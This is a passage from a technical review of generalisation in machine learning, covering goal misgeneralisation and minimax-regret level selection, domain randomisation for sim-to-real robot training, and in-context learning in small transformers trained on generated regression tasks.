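The fixed routine, which takes no input from the screen, gets almost as far as the standard agent. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the 3.63-point difference to the standard agent's skill at avoiding obstacles. They also show the standard agent jumping against the end wall with the coin visible behind it. The agent with the human choice turned back for the coin in the same situation.

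The agent's lead of 16.20 points over the fixed routine suggests that the method shifted its goal. The paper overstates the result when it claims to have solved the problem, since the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The paper also reports no result, under the same scoring, for an agent trained with rewards on moved coins, so we can't tell how many of the missed coins were reachable. The scoring differs from that of Langosco and colleagues, so the result can't be compared directly with the 2% result. The algorithm is proprietary, and the results come from the company that owns it.

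The method avoids having to score new cases, which would matter where no verifier exists, but someone still had to supply levels with the coin in a different place.

### Regret

Sometimes a generator already produces such levels, but so rarely that an agent can afford to fail them. An algorithm could look for them if it had a way to recognise levels that the agent handles badly. A low score is not enough, because some levels are hard or impossible for everyone. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use regret, which is the best achievable return in a level minus the agent's return:

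$$\text{regret}(\pi, \text{level}) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \text{level}) - V(\pi, \text{level})$$

Here π is the agent's way of acting, and V is its expected return, the total reward it can expect in a level, with later rewards counting slightly less. The maximum is over all possible ways of acting.

An imaginary generator puts the coin at the end of 99% of levels and halfway along the other 1%. The coin is worth 10 points, and a perfect player always gets it. One agent runs right and touches the halfway coin by accident in a fifth of the levels that have one. Another goes for the coin wherever it is, but is clumsy and dies in one level out of ten.

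| Agent | Return, coin at the end | Return, coin halfway | Average return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs right | 10 | 2 | 9.92 | 8 |
| Goes for the coin, clumsily | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for the highest average return, so it favours the agent that runs right unless more than 12.5% of the levels have a coin halfway along. Minimax regret means choosing the agent whose worst regret is smallest. It favours the agent that goes for the coin, whose worst regret is 1, compared with 8 for the agent that runs right. This would be true even if only one level in a million had a halfway coin.

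To train an agent this way, developers pair it with an adversary, a program that keeps choosing training levels on which the agent's regret is high. Dennis and colleagues proposed this form of unsupervised environment design in 2020. The agent that runs right has no regret on ordinary levels and 8 points of regret on levels with the coin halfway along. The adversary therefore selects the halfway-coin levels, which go from 1% of the agent's training to nearly all of it. Once the agent has learned to collect these coins, its regret on those levels falls, and the adversary switches to the levels where regret is now highest.

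An adversary that looked for the lowest return would get stuck on unsolvable levels. Suppose a third level has its coin sealed behind walls. Every agent scores 0 there, so this adversary would choose it forever, even though the level's regret is 0 − 0 = 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran this comparison in a maze where 18% of the ordinary generated levels were unsolvable. When the adversary minimised return, unsolvable levels made up about 80% of its selections in most runs, and the agents failed even in ordinary mazes.

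They also prove two results about idealised training. A level is separating if the goal and the shortcut call for different behaviour in it, and all returns are scaled to between 0 and 1. If separating levels make up a share α of training, an agent that always follows the shortcut has an average return at most α below the best possible. Real training usually stops a small distance ε below that best average, so when α is no larger than ε, it can stop at an agent with the wrong goal. This shows only that the failure is possible, because training could still find an agent with the right goal.

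The second result concerns minimax regret. If an agent sees the whole level and its regret is at most ε on every level, then its average regret is at most ε on any mixture of those levels, because an average cannot exceed the maximum. This holds even if the mixture contains only separating levels.

### Searching for rare levels

To test how close practical methods come to this ideal, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three 13 by 13 mazes, modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and reaching the dish without the cheese ended the episode with no reward. The third was a version of Keys and Chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in separating levels. The share of separating levels ranged from 10% down to 0.001%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. All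 the main tests used separating levels.

They compared three ways of choosing training levels:

- Domain randomisation draws them at random from the generator.
- Prioritised level replay also samples from the generator, but it keeps a store of 4,096 levels with high regret and trains the agent only on those.
- ACCEL does the same and also makes 12 small random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the new versions if their regret is high.

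In the main experiments, the edits could produce many variants of a separating level already in the store, but they could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one.

With domain randomisation, separating levels had to make up about 10% of training in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests, but only 1% in the dish maze, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule. Longer training helped a little. When 0.1% of levels in the dish maze were separating levels, the failure gradually went away as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. When they were rarer than that, domain randomisation still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

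In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked when separating levels made up 1% of the generator's levels, and some worked with a smaller share. The best combination, ACCEL with exact knowledge of each level's highest achievable return, largely avoided the failure in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%. A run of 200 million steps samples about 1.6 million levels from the generator, so at that share only about 16 would be separating levels. ACCEL could build on these by copying and editing them.

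Maps of the corner maze show positions where some agents trained with the regret-based methods still failed to fetch the cheese. These methods also took about twice as long to run, because measuring regret requires playing extra levels.

In the dish maze, the researchers deliberately marked the dish six times in the agent's input and the cheese only once, to make the dish easier to learn. When they marked the dish only once, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares. More markings made domain randomisation much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

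### Estimating the best possible score

Calculating regret requires knowing the best achievable return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues computed it from the shortest path in the two cheese mazes. In Keys and Chests, their program had to check 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests for each level. Most real tasks have no comparable method, so the best achievable return is rarely known.

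They therefore also tested an estimate that works anywhere, which is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a level minus its current average there. This estimate is too low in levels where the agent has never done well. If a level allows a return of 3, but the agent has never scored more than 1 and averages 1 now, the estimate is 0 and the true regret is 2, so the adversary will pass over the level.

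This appears to be what went wrong in Keys and Chests. Separating levels there have few chests, so an agent seldom gets a high return by chance. With estimated regret, the adversary failed to favour those levels, and ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. The researchers suggest that ACCEL's flexibility became a disadvantage because it let the biased estimates mislead the adversary further. The same method did well in the same maze with exact regret, which suggests that the estimate was the cause.

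The method also relies on a correct reward in the separating levels. This is not a problem for cheese in a maze, but in other tasks the reward function may be least reliable in the unusual cases that the adversary selects.

### Stagnation

A further problem arises when the agent cannot see the whole level, as in CoinRun, where the screen shows only the character's surroundings. Two levels might look identical up to a fork with no way back, with a coin worth 10 points on the upper path in one and on the lower path in the other. The best possible score in each level is 10, so an agent that always goes up has a regret of 0 in the first and 10 in the second. An agent that chooses either path with equal probability has an expected regret of 5 in both, and no agent can get its worst-case expected regret below that.

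The adversary will therefore keep choosing the fork, although the agent has nothing left to learn there. The agent might also have a regret of 4 in another level, scoring 6 when it could learn to score 10. Training for minimax regret doesn't push it to improve there, because 4 is less than 5. This problem is called regret stagnation. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem, it weakens the guarantee from ε to ε + g, where g is the lowest worst-case regret that any agent can reach minus the lowest average regret possible on the levels the agent later encounters. If the agent encounters only levels like the second one, g is 5 points and the guarantee is very weak.

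Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a refinement by Beukman and colleagues (2024) that applies the criterion in stages. The first stage minimises the worst regret. Each later stage takes the agents that tied and minimises the worst regret over the remaining levels. In the example, an agent that does as well as possible at the fork would still have to improve from 6 to 10 elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test this refinement. The agent sees the entire level in their three mazes, so this kind of unavoidable regret cannot arise there.

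### Levels the generator cannot produce

All these methods search only the levels that the generator or the edits can produce. When the generator produced no separating levels and no edit could create one, even ACCEL with exact regret trained agents that pursued the wrong goal. In a separate experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed one edit per level to move the cheese at random. With this hand-written edit, ACCEL filled its store with separating levels and avoided the failure, although the generator still produced none.

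The office assistant's generator has no such edit. In all 1,200 of its scenarios, the urgent senders are exactly the non-owners, so an adversary measuring the regret of an assistant that refuses urgent requests would always get zero.

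## A robot hand trained on randomised simulations

Developers train robots in simulators because reinforcement learning can take millions of attempts, and a real robot is slow and breaks. But simulated friction, motors and camera images all differ somewhat from the real ones, and roboticists call these differences the reality gap. The robot eventually has to work in the real world, but its policy, the network that chooses its movements, can come to depend on details that exist only in the simulation.

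Developers can narrow the gap through system identification, measuring the real robot and tuning the simulator until the two behave alike. This is slow, and simulators still leave out effects such as wear and slack in the gears. Domain randomisation depends less on an accurate simulator. Developers vary the simulator's appearance and physics so widely that the real world falls within what the policy can handle, even if no single simulation matches it. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea to 1997, when Jakobi proposed completely randomising the parts of a simulator that have no basis in reality and slightly randomising the parts that do.

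### Random hallways and random textures

In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) trained a drone to avoid collisions indoors without showing it any real images. They designed nine training hallways by hand and randomised the wall textures, lighting and furniture. The real drone flew an average of 27 metres between collisions in one university building and 14 metres in another. On one flight it crashed into a glass door that reflected the hallway, because no training hallway had a reflective door.

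To check whether the randomisation helped, they trained several networks to find free space in images and tested them on 620 real images. The network trained on randomised hallways did better than one trained on the same hallways with fixed textures and lighting, and better than one trained on a realistic 3D reconstruction of a hallway in one of the test buildings.

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects on a table from a single camera image. They used simulated images in which every surface had a random flat colour, gradient or checker pattern. The network's average error was about 1.5 cm on real images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot that relied on the network picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

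With 10,000 training images, accuracy dropped sharply when the images used fewer than 1,000 different textures. Leaving out one kind of variation entirely had a narrower effect. When the simulated table held no other objects, the error for a lone real object rose only from 1.3 to 1.5 cm, but the error on a cluttered real table rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm.

Tobin and colleagues kept the table at a fixed height and gained only a little from moving the camera. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested models that turn images and instructions into movements. In those tests, varying the table height and moving the camera each helped more than any other single change, although randomising everything together worked best. Which changes matter apparently depends on the task and the model.

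### Automatic domain randomisation

In 2018, OpenAI's robotics team trained a humanoid robot hand to turn a block, using randomisation ranges they had adjusted by hand over several months. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) automated the adjustment and moved on to a harder object. Existing software computed the sequence of turns that solves the puzzle. The policy had to carry out the sequence as a series of goals, each either to flip the whole cube or to rotate its top face by a quarter turn.

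Their algorithm, automatic domain randomisation (ADR), works as follows:

1. Each parameter, such as friction or cube size, starts at a single value based on the real equipment, so the lower and upper bounds of its range are the same.
2. The algorithm picks a parameter at random and fixes it at one of its bounds. It draws all the other parameters from their current ranges, runs the policy and counts the goals it reaches.
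3. After 240 such episodes at one bound, the algorithm averages the counts. If the average is 20 or more, it moves the bound one step outwards. If the average is 10 or less, it moves the bound one step inwards. Otherwise the bound stays where it is.
4. The policy keeps training throughout. About half of the episodes test a bound, and the rest draw every parameter from within its range.

For cube size, the simulator used the formula

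$$\text{size} = 57\text{ mm} \times e^{0.15\lambda}$$

where λ starts at 0 and changes by 0.02 per step, so each step changes the size by 0.3%, or about 0.17 mm. The table follows the upper bound through five updates. The average scores are invented, but the thresholds and step size are the real ones.

| Update | Cube size tested | Average goals reached (invented) | Decision | New upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
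| 1 | 57.00 mm | 27 | Widen | 57.17 mm |
| 2 | 57.17 mm | 22 | Widen | 57.34 mm |
| 3 | 57.34 mm | 15 | No change | 57.34 mm |
| 4 | 57.34 mm | 9 | Narrow | 57.17 mm |
| 5 | 57.17 mm | 21 | Widen | 57.34 mm |

The score can fall between the third and fourth updates even though the cube is the same size, because the ranges for friction, gravity and the other parameters may have widened. The lower bound moves separately in the same way.

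By the end of the actual training run, cube size ranged from 49 to 66 mm and gravity from 6 to 14 m/s² (Earth's is 9.8). With these settings, the upper bound for cube size needs about 49 more steps outwards than inwards to reach 66 mm, which takes at least 11,760 test episodes for that bound alone.

The rule resembles the one in Frogs, where difficulty rose after each win and fell after each loss. Developers use similar rules to adjust reasoning puzzles for language models. Starting small helped here too. New policies that Akkaya and colleagues trained on wide ranges from the beginning learned more slowly than those trained with ADR, and the widest ranges slowed learning the most.

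### Results on the real hand

The system used a separate network to estimate the cube's position and orientation from three cameras. When trained without randomisation, this network misjudged the orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and by 129 degrees on real images. With hand-set randomisation, the errors were 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

For the policy, Akkaya and colleagues first compared ADR with hand-set ranges on the older task of turning a block. Two policies trained for just under 14 days each, with identical settings apart from the ranges. The researchers measured how broad the ranges were by averaging the logarithm of their widths,

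$$H = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \ln(\text{upper bound}_i - \text{lower bound}_i)$$

where d is the number of parameters. H was 0.126 for ADR and at most −0.348 for the hand-set ranges, so ADR's ranges were typically at least e^0.474, or 1.6, times as wide.

The policy trained on hand-set ranges did slightly better than the ADR policy in simulations that used those ranges, averaging 42.5 successes in a row out of a possible 50, compared with 40.5. On the real hand, it averaged only 2.7, compared with 13.3 for the ADR policy. Testing in new simulations from the same generator had not revealed this difference.

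The hand-set ranges were at a disadvantage in this comparison, because the team had tuned them in 2018 and had since changed both the hand and the simulator. The original 2018 policy averaged 18.8 successes on the old equipment, more than ADR achieved in two weeks, but only 4.0 on the new equipment. So hand-tuning can work, but it may need repeating whenever the equipment changes. A much longer ADR run at a larger scale averaged 32.0.

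For the Rubik's cube, the researchers used one random scramble of 26 face rotations and 17 flips, for a total of 43 goals. They started each trial with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is as hard for the hand as solving it but easier to set up. Completing half the scramble meant reaching 22 goals, equivalent to solving a cube that needs about 15 face rotations. Most policies got the face angles from sensors inside the cube, but in one test the cameras had to supply those too. Each row of the table covers ten trials.

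| Policy | Source of face angles | Average goals reached | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, about two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, about two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, months of training | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, best policy after months of training | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
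| The same best policy | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The 20% is two trials out of ten, and a third trial ended one goal short. Only the two-week policies allow a fair comparison between ADR and hand-set ranges, and neither completed half of the scramble. The best policy trained for months and drew on a run with roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. During that time the team also changed the network and improved the simulator, so wider ranges alone don't explain the rise from 3.8 to 26.8 goals.

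### Identifying the physics during a trial

A policy without memory has to respond to the same observation in the same way in every simulation. If a light cube needs a gentle push and a heavy one needs a hard push, the policy might learn a medium push that works tolerably for both. A policy with memory can push once, observe how far the cube moved and adjust the next push.

Akkaya and colleagues used a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers forward from one moment to the next. The network's parameters no longer changed after training, so anything it learned about the cube during a trial had to be stored in the numbers it carried forward. The researchers expected wide randomisation ranges to encourage learning during a trial, because a network of limited size cannot memorise a separate solution for every possible simulation.

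They tested this in 10,000 simulated trials of up to 50 flips each. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. The cube also starts in a less convenient position, which could also slow the first flip, so the researchers erased the policy's memory after the 10th and 30th flips without changing the cube or the physics. The next flip took longer, and then the times fell again.

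In other trials, they kept the memory and suddenly changed the physics. This also slowed the policy down, and it caused more failures than erasing the memory did, probably because the policy was still acting on what it had learned about the old physics. When they disabled a random joint of the hand, failures jumped and then gradually declined.

Erasing the memory showed that the policy relied on it. To find out what the memory contained, the researchers trained a small second network to predict from it whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. At the start of a trial the predictions were close to chance, but within seconds more than 80% were correct. Predictions about the cube's mass were right only 50 to 60% of the time, perhaps because mass matters less for rotating a face. In the block task, predictions of size were more accurate when the policy had trained on wider ranges.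 After 4.8 seconds, 68% were correct for the narrowest ranges and 83% for the widest of the four that the researchers tested.

A network can store information that it never uses, so the guessing experiment would not be convincing without the experiment that erased the policy's memory. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that the policy identified the current physics and adjusted to it, at least in simulation. On the real hand, the researchers only noticed that the policy seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial. Every policy they tested there had a memory, so those trials cannot show how much memory contributed.

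### Cautious policies and missing effects

Very wide ranges can make a policy cautious, because it has to choose movements that are safe under conditions it will never meet. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) compared three range widths for a walking robot. The robot's forward speed was off by 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 with medium ones and 0.27 with wide ones. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) describes the same trade-off: too much randomisation limits performance. ADR's thresholds don't prevent this, because they are based on how many goals a policy reaches, not on how much faster it could have reached them with narrower ranges.

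According to *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), this caution is why randomisation has fallen out of use in favour of more careful system identification. That seems too strong, at least for robot hands. *WM-Craftnet* (2026) combines both methods to train a hand that rotates objects. OpenAI's team had also combined them. When they corrected how the simulated fingers bend and calibrated their movement, a policy's average on a simplified Rubik's cube rose from 4.8 to 14.3 face rotations, though each average came from only ten trials.

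ADR also cannot vary anything that the simulator leaves out. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that it adapts only the parameters its developers selected. Akkaya and colleagues tried to cover unknown effects with a second network that interfered with the hand:

$$a = (1 - \alpha)\,a_{\text{policy}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{random}}$$

Here a is the movement that the simulated hand carries out, and α is the strength of the interference, which ADR adjusted like any other parameter. The researchers redrew the second network's parameters at random for every episode. They also tried training a network to interfere as effectively as possible, but the random networks produced policies that transferred better between simulations, perhaps because their interference was more varied. Random interference can imitate a motor fault that nobody thought to model, but it would not have helped the drone with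 the glass door.

### Adding real data

Since 2025, many researchers have combined simulation with recordings from real robots. In one method, offline domain randomisation, developers fit the randomisation ranges to existing recordings before training, so that the simulations concentrate on plausible physics. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) analyses this method.

Another method, co-training, mixes simulated and real examples. *HyperSim* (2026) writes the quantity that training minimises as

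$$L = \alpha L_{\text{simulated}} + (1 - \alpha) L_{\text{real}}$$

where each L is the policy's error in imitating one set of demonstrations and α is the probability of drawing a simulated example. Suppose that developers have 100,000 simulated examples and 100 real ones, and set α to 0.99. Training then draws each real example about ten times as often as each simulated one. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) reports that adding simulated data improved performance by 38% on average, even though the simulations differed noticeably from the real set-ups.

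Training can also continue on the robot itself. *SERNF* (2026) describes a hand that learns to rotate a cube in randomised simulations and then practises on a real cube for seven rounds of 15 minutes. Training on widely randomised simulations can make a policy cautious. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) proposes letting the policy adapt after deployment, within safety constraints, so that it can become less cautious.

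### Learned simulators

Developers can also train a neural network to act as the simulator. This network, called a world model, learns from recordings to predict what a robot's cameras or other sensors will register after each action. It can reproduce effects that no programmer has described, provided they occur in the recordings.

Some world models are much more useful than others. In *BWM* (2026), a policy trained on 50 real demonstrations per task succeeded in an average of 50.67% of attempts on real robots across six tasks. Adding 40 demonstrations generated by the BWM world model raised this to 71.00%. Adding 40 from another model, WorldGym, lowered it to 46.67%, and success on one task fell from 64% to 28%.

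A likely reason for such failures is that a world model can produce convincing video that doesn't follow the robot's commands. If the gripper in the video closes on the cup whatever the policy does, the policy learns nothing about how to grasp it. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compared an existing world model with one designed to follow commands more closely. The new model improved the policy on all four real tasks, while the existing one failed to improve it or made it worse on two of them.

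Reinforcement learning inside a world model can work too. *Physical Canvas* (2026) used a model that predicts touch as well as vision, and the training raised one policy's average success on real tasks from 59.1% to 70.8%. A weaker policy improved from 11.2% to 19.1% but still failed every attempt at two of the four tasks. In *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), policies trained in learned simulators improved but remained behind those trained in an ordinary physics simulator. All were tested in the physics simulator, which favoured the policies trained there.

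A world model can also accurately predict how well a policy works without being a good source of varied training. In *WoVR+* (2026), success rates in the world model had a correlation of 0.97 with those on the real robot across six combinations of task and policy. The researchers also trained a policy on successful attempts generated by the world model. The policy's success rate rose from 71% to 91% when attempts began from fixed starting positions, but only from 72.66% to 76.56% when the starting positions varied.

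## Small transformers on generated regression problems

The robot hand's network adjusted to a cube's physics during a trial even though its parameters no longer changed. Language models can similarly work out a task from examples in their input while their parameters stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, given a prompt that lists a few English words with their Italian translations, a model can translate the next word.

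It is hard to tell whether a large language model is recognising a task from its training or learning a new one on the spot, because nobody can list the tasks in its training text. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch on generated regression problems, where they could set the number of tasks exactly.

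### The set-up

Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, the weight vector w. An example consists of eight random inputs x and one output

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_8x_8 + \text{noise}$$

where the noise has a variance of 0.25. The transformer reads a sequence of up to 16 examples that share the same w. For each one, it has to predict y from the inputs and the earlier examples. It never sees w.

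Before training, the researchers drew a fixed set of M weight vectors from a normal distribution. Each vector defines one task, so M is the task diversity. Every training sequence used one of these vectors with fresh inputs and noise, so no sequence repeated and only the weight vectors were useful to memorise. A standard run had 128 million sequences, or 2 million per task with 64 tasks and about 3,900 per task with 32,768. For the held-out test, the researchers drew new weight vectors from the same normal distribution.

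### Memorising and ridge regression

An advantage of this problem is that one can calculate the best possible predictions, both for a model that has memorised the M vectors and for one that must handle any vector. The memorising estimator compares every stored vector with the examples so far and takes a weighted average:

$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \left(y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\right)^2\right)$$

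Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and the weights p add up to 1. A stored vector that predicts the examples badly gets almost no weight. No other method has a lower average error on the M training tasks.

The general method is ridge regression:

$$\hat{w} = (X^{\mathsf T}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}y$$

where X is the table of inputs so far, y the list of outputs and I the identity matrix. Ridge finds the weights that fit the examples and pulls them slightly towards zero, since a few noisy examples could otherwise produce extreme values. It stores no vectors. It is the best possible method when w can be any vector from the normal distribution.

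With one input instead of eight, the ridge estimate of the weight is Σxy / (Σx² + 0.25). Suppose training used only two weights, 1 and −1. The table compares a task from training with a new task whose weight is 0.5. The examples contain no noise, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| True weight | Examples so far (x, y) | Memorising estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (from training) | (1, 1) | 0.999 | 0.80 |
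| 1 (from training) | (1, 1), (2, 2) | 1.000 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 (new) | (1, 0.5) | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 (new) | (1, 0.5), (2, 1) | 1.00 | 0.48 |

On the training task, the memorising estimate is almost exact after one example, while ridge needs more examples. On the new task, the second example brings the ridge estimate closer to 0.5 but moves the memorising estimate further from it, because the only candidates are 1 and −1, and 1 fits both examples much better.

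The training score depends only on the M training tasks, so a transformer that ends up with ridge scores worse in training than it would with the memorising estimator, however large M is.

### From one solution to the other

With up to about 64 training tasks, the larger of the two main transformers performed like the memorising estimator, close to optimal on the training tasks and poor on new ones. With more training tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. At 32,768, it did as well as ridge regression on new tasks, including tasks halfway between two training vectors.

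The memorising estimator would also approach ridge if it had enough stored vectors to cover all the possibilities. But at 2¹⁵ tasks it was still much worse than ridge on new tasks, so the transformer must have been using a different method.

The improvement was gradual, so it is hard to say where one solution ends and the other begins. Raventós and colleagues found a clearer boundary by doubling and quadrupling the number of sequences per task without adding tasks. The extra training brought the transformer closer to ridge when there were enough tasks, but with fewer tasks it encouraged memorising and made the transformer worse at new ones. The threshold lay between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks for the larger transformer and near 2¹¹·⁵, or about 2,900, for the smaller one, which had half as many layers.

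The threshold also grew in proportion to the number of inputs, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks with 8 inputs to 2¹⁵ with 16 and 2¹⁶ with 32. This is slow compared with the number of stored vectors needed to cover the possibilities, which grows exponentially. A stronger penalty on large parameters lowered the threshold but made the predictions less accurate.

Adding layers to the smaller transformer or widening it raised the threshold, but widening the larger one made no difference. In Procgen, by contrast, larger networks did better on new levels than smaller ones trained on the same 500 levels. The reason may be that even a small transformer can learn ridge regression with eight inputs, so extra size mainly helps it memorise, whereas the small networks in Procgen could still barely play the games.

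### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is limited capacity. As in the storage argument, a transformer that cannot store thousands of vectors has to use a method that doesn't need them. Enlarging small transformers raised their thresholds, which fits this explanation. But a transformer that was only short of space might still store the vectors imprecisely. To test this, Raventós and colleagues blurred each stored vector in the memorising estimator and tuned the amount of blur for the best results on new tasks, but the transformer still did better than the estimator.

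Nguyen and Reddy explain the switch by learning speed. They used a different task, in which a network reads 100 items, each labelled +1 or −1 at random, and then has to label one more item that is a copy of one of the 100. All the items come from a fixed collection. The network can memorise the label of every item in the collection, or it can find the copy in the sequence and read off its label, which also works for new items. The researchers simplified the network to a memorising part and a lookup part whose outputs add up. In their equations, the lookup part learns at a speed proportional to

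$$c = \text{average probability that the memorising part gives to the wrong label}$$

At the start, c is about one half. It shrinks as memorising progresses, because the lookup part can learn only from the remaining errors. If the memorising part finishes first, c reaches zero and the lookup part never develops. Larger collections take longer to memorise, and above about 10,000 items the lookup part finished first. Near this threshold, the random starting parameters determined whether a run memorised or learned to look up, and few runs ended in between.

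Capacity still matters in this account, because if the memorising part is too small to store the whole collection, c never reaches zero and the lookup part always develops eventually.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, leave the circuits aside and ask which solution an ideal learner with a preference for simplicity would choose. They treat the transformer's prediction as a weighted average of the memorising estimator's and the general one's. The weights come from the log odds in favour of memorising:

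$$\text{log odds} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K$$

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorising estimator's average training error is, and ΔK is how much more complex that estimator is. To estimate complexity, the researchers ran ordinary compression programs on each estimator's code and data and raised the compressed size to a fitted power. α and γ are also fitted.

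Early in training, when N is small, complexity matters most, which favours ridge. As N grows, the memorising estimator's better fit matters more. Adding tasks makes memorising less favourable, because there is more to store and storing it helps less. The formula has only three fitted numbers, and it matched the transformers' regression predictions with an average R² of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match.

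This is nearly the storage argument with a clock added. It answers a question that capacity alone leaves open, which is why a transformer that fails to memorise should end up with ridge and not with some other imperfect method. However, it does not describe how the training steps arrive at the trade-off, so it could be true at the same time as the learning-speed explanation. (Reddy is a co-author of both papers.)

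### Generalisation that fades

If the weight on fit keeps growing, a transformer that has learned the general method should eventually lose it. Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of steps after which memorising takes over:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta K}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

If α were 0.5, the exponent would be 2, so doubling the ratio of ΔK to ΔL would make the general method last four times as long. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed that this time grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

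Researchers call this fading transient generalisation. Raventós and colleagues had seen it in their smaller transformer, which first approached ridge and then moved away when the number of tasks, M, was below the threshold. The time of closest approach grew in proportion to about M⁰·⁴⁷, so four times as many tasks delayed it by a factor of about 1.9. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies the same effect at intermediate task diversity and also explains it by a trade-off between error and complexity that shifts during training.

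The training error continues to fall while the transformer gets worse at new tasks, so a developer would notice the decline only by testing on held-out tasks throughout training.

Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits behind both solutions. Their transformers read long sequences built from ten symbols. Markov chains generated the sequences, so the probability of each symbol depended only on the one before it. The general solution is to find earlier occurrences of the current symbol and count which symbols followed them. The memorising solution is to identify which training chain produced the sequence and recall its probabilities.

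The memorising circuit condensed the whole sequence into one vector that identified the chain. When the researchers took this vector from one chain's sequence and inserted it while the transformer processed another chain's sequence, the predictions followed the first chain's probabilities.

When trained on fewer than about 94 chains, the transformer memorised them without ever learning to count what followed each symbol. Between 94 and about 7,000 chains, it learned to count first and memorised later. Above 7,000, it should keep counting however long training lasts.

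Learning speed sets the lower threshold. When the researchers slowed the learning of the counting circuit, this threshold roughly doubled, although the network could store as much as before. When they sped up memorising by giving the network the chain's identity, the threshold rose about tenfold.

Capacity appears to set the upper threshold. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns the vector into predictions cut the threshold to a tenth. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, since no experiment can show that a transformer will never memorise. The time between learning to count and memorising grew roughly in proportion to

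$$\frac{1}{(7000 - K)^2}$$

where K is the number of chains. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 chains would thus make the general method last about four times as long. A separate extrapolation, from the share of chains that the transformer had memorised, put the limit at about 5,000.

So learning speed and capacity both matter, but at different numbers of tasks. The regression threshold that Raventós and colleagues found seems closer to the higher of these numbers, because their smaller transformer also temporarily behaved like ridge regression when trained on fewer tasks than the threshold.

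Researchers still disagree about what happens above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues report that more training then only brings the transformer closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers to predict balls drawn from urns and saw a slow drift towards memorising even with many urns. If regression works the same way, the threshold partly reflects how long the transformers were trained. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller transformer four times as long and its threshold did not change, but they also lowered the learning rate towards the end of each run, which might have hidden a slow drift.

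### Test tasks from a different distribution

Raventós and colleagues drew the held-out weight vectors from the same normal distribution as the training ones, though they describe the held-out tasks as fundamentally new. In the office assistant example, this corresponds to the easiest kind of held-out test, which uses new scenarios from the same generator. In another version, they drew all the weights from a Laplace distribution, which produces more values near zero and more extreme ones. With enough tasks, the transformers then learned the best method for Laplace weights, which is not ridge, so the general solution is general only for the generator that produced the training tasks.

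*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact formula for a simplified transformer's error when training and test tasks come from different distributions. The regression weights can vary a lot in some directions and little in others. The transformer uses linear attention, which leaves out some of the usual steps so that the mathematics remains solvable.

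The error depends on how well the directions match. A rough measure of mismatch, which the researchers use to build intuition, divides the variance of the test weights by the variance of the training weights in each direction and averages the results. Suppose there are two directions with training variances of 1.8 and 0.2:

| Test tasks | Variance in each direction | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 1.8 and 0.2 | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 |
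| Only the direction that varied a lot | 2 and 0 | (1.11 + 0) / 2 = 0.56 |
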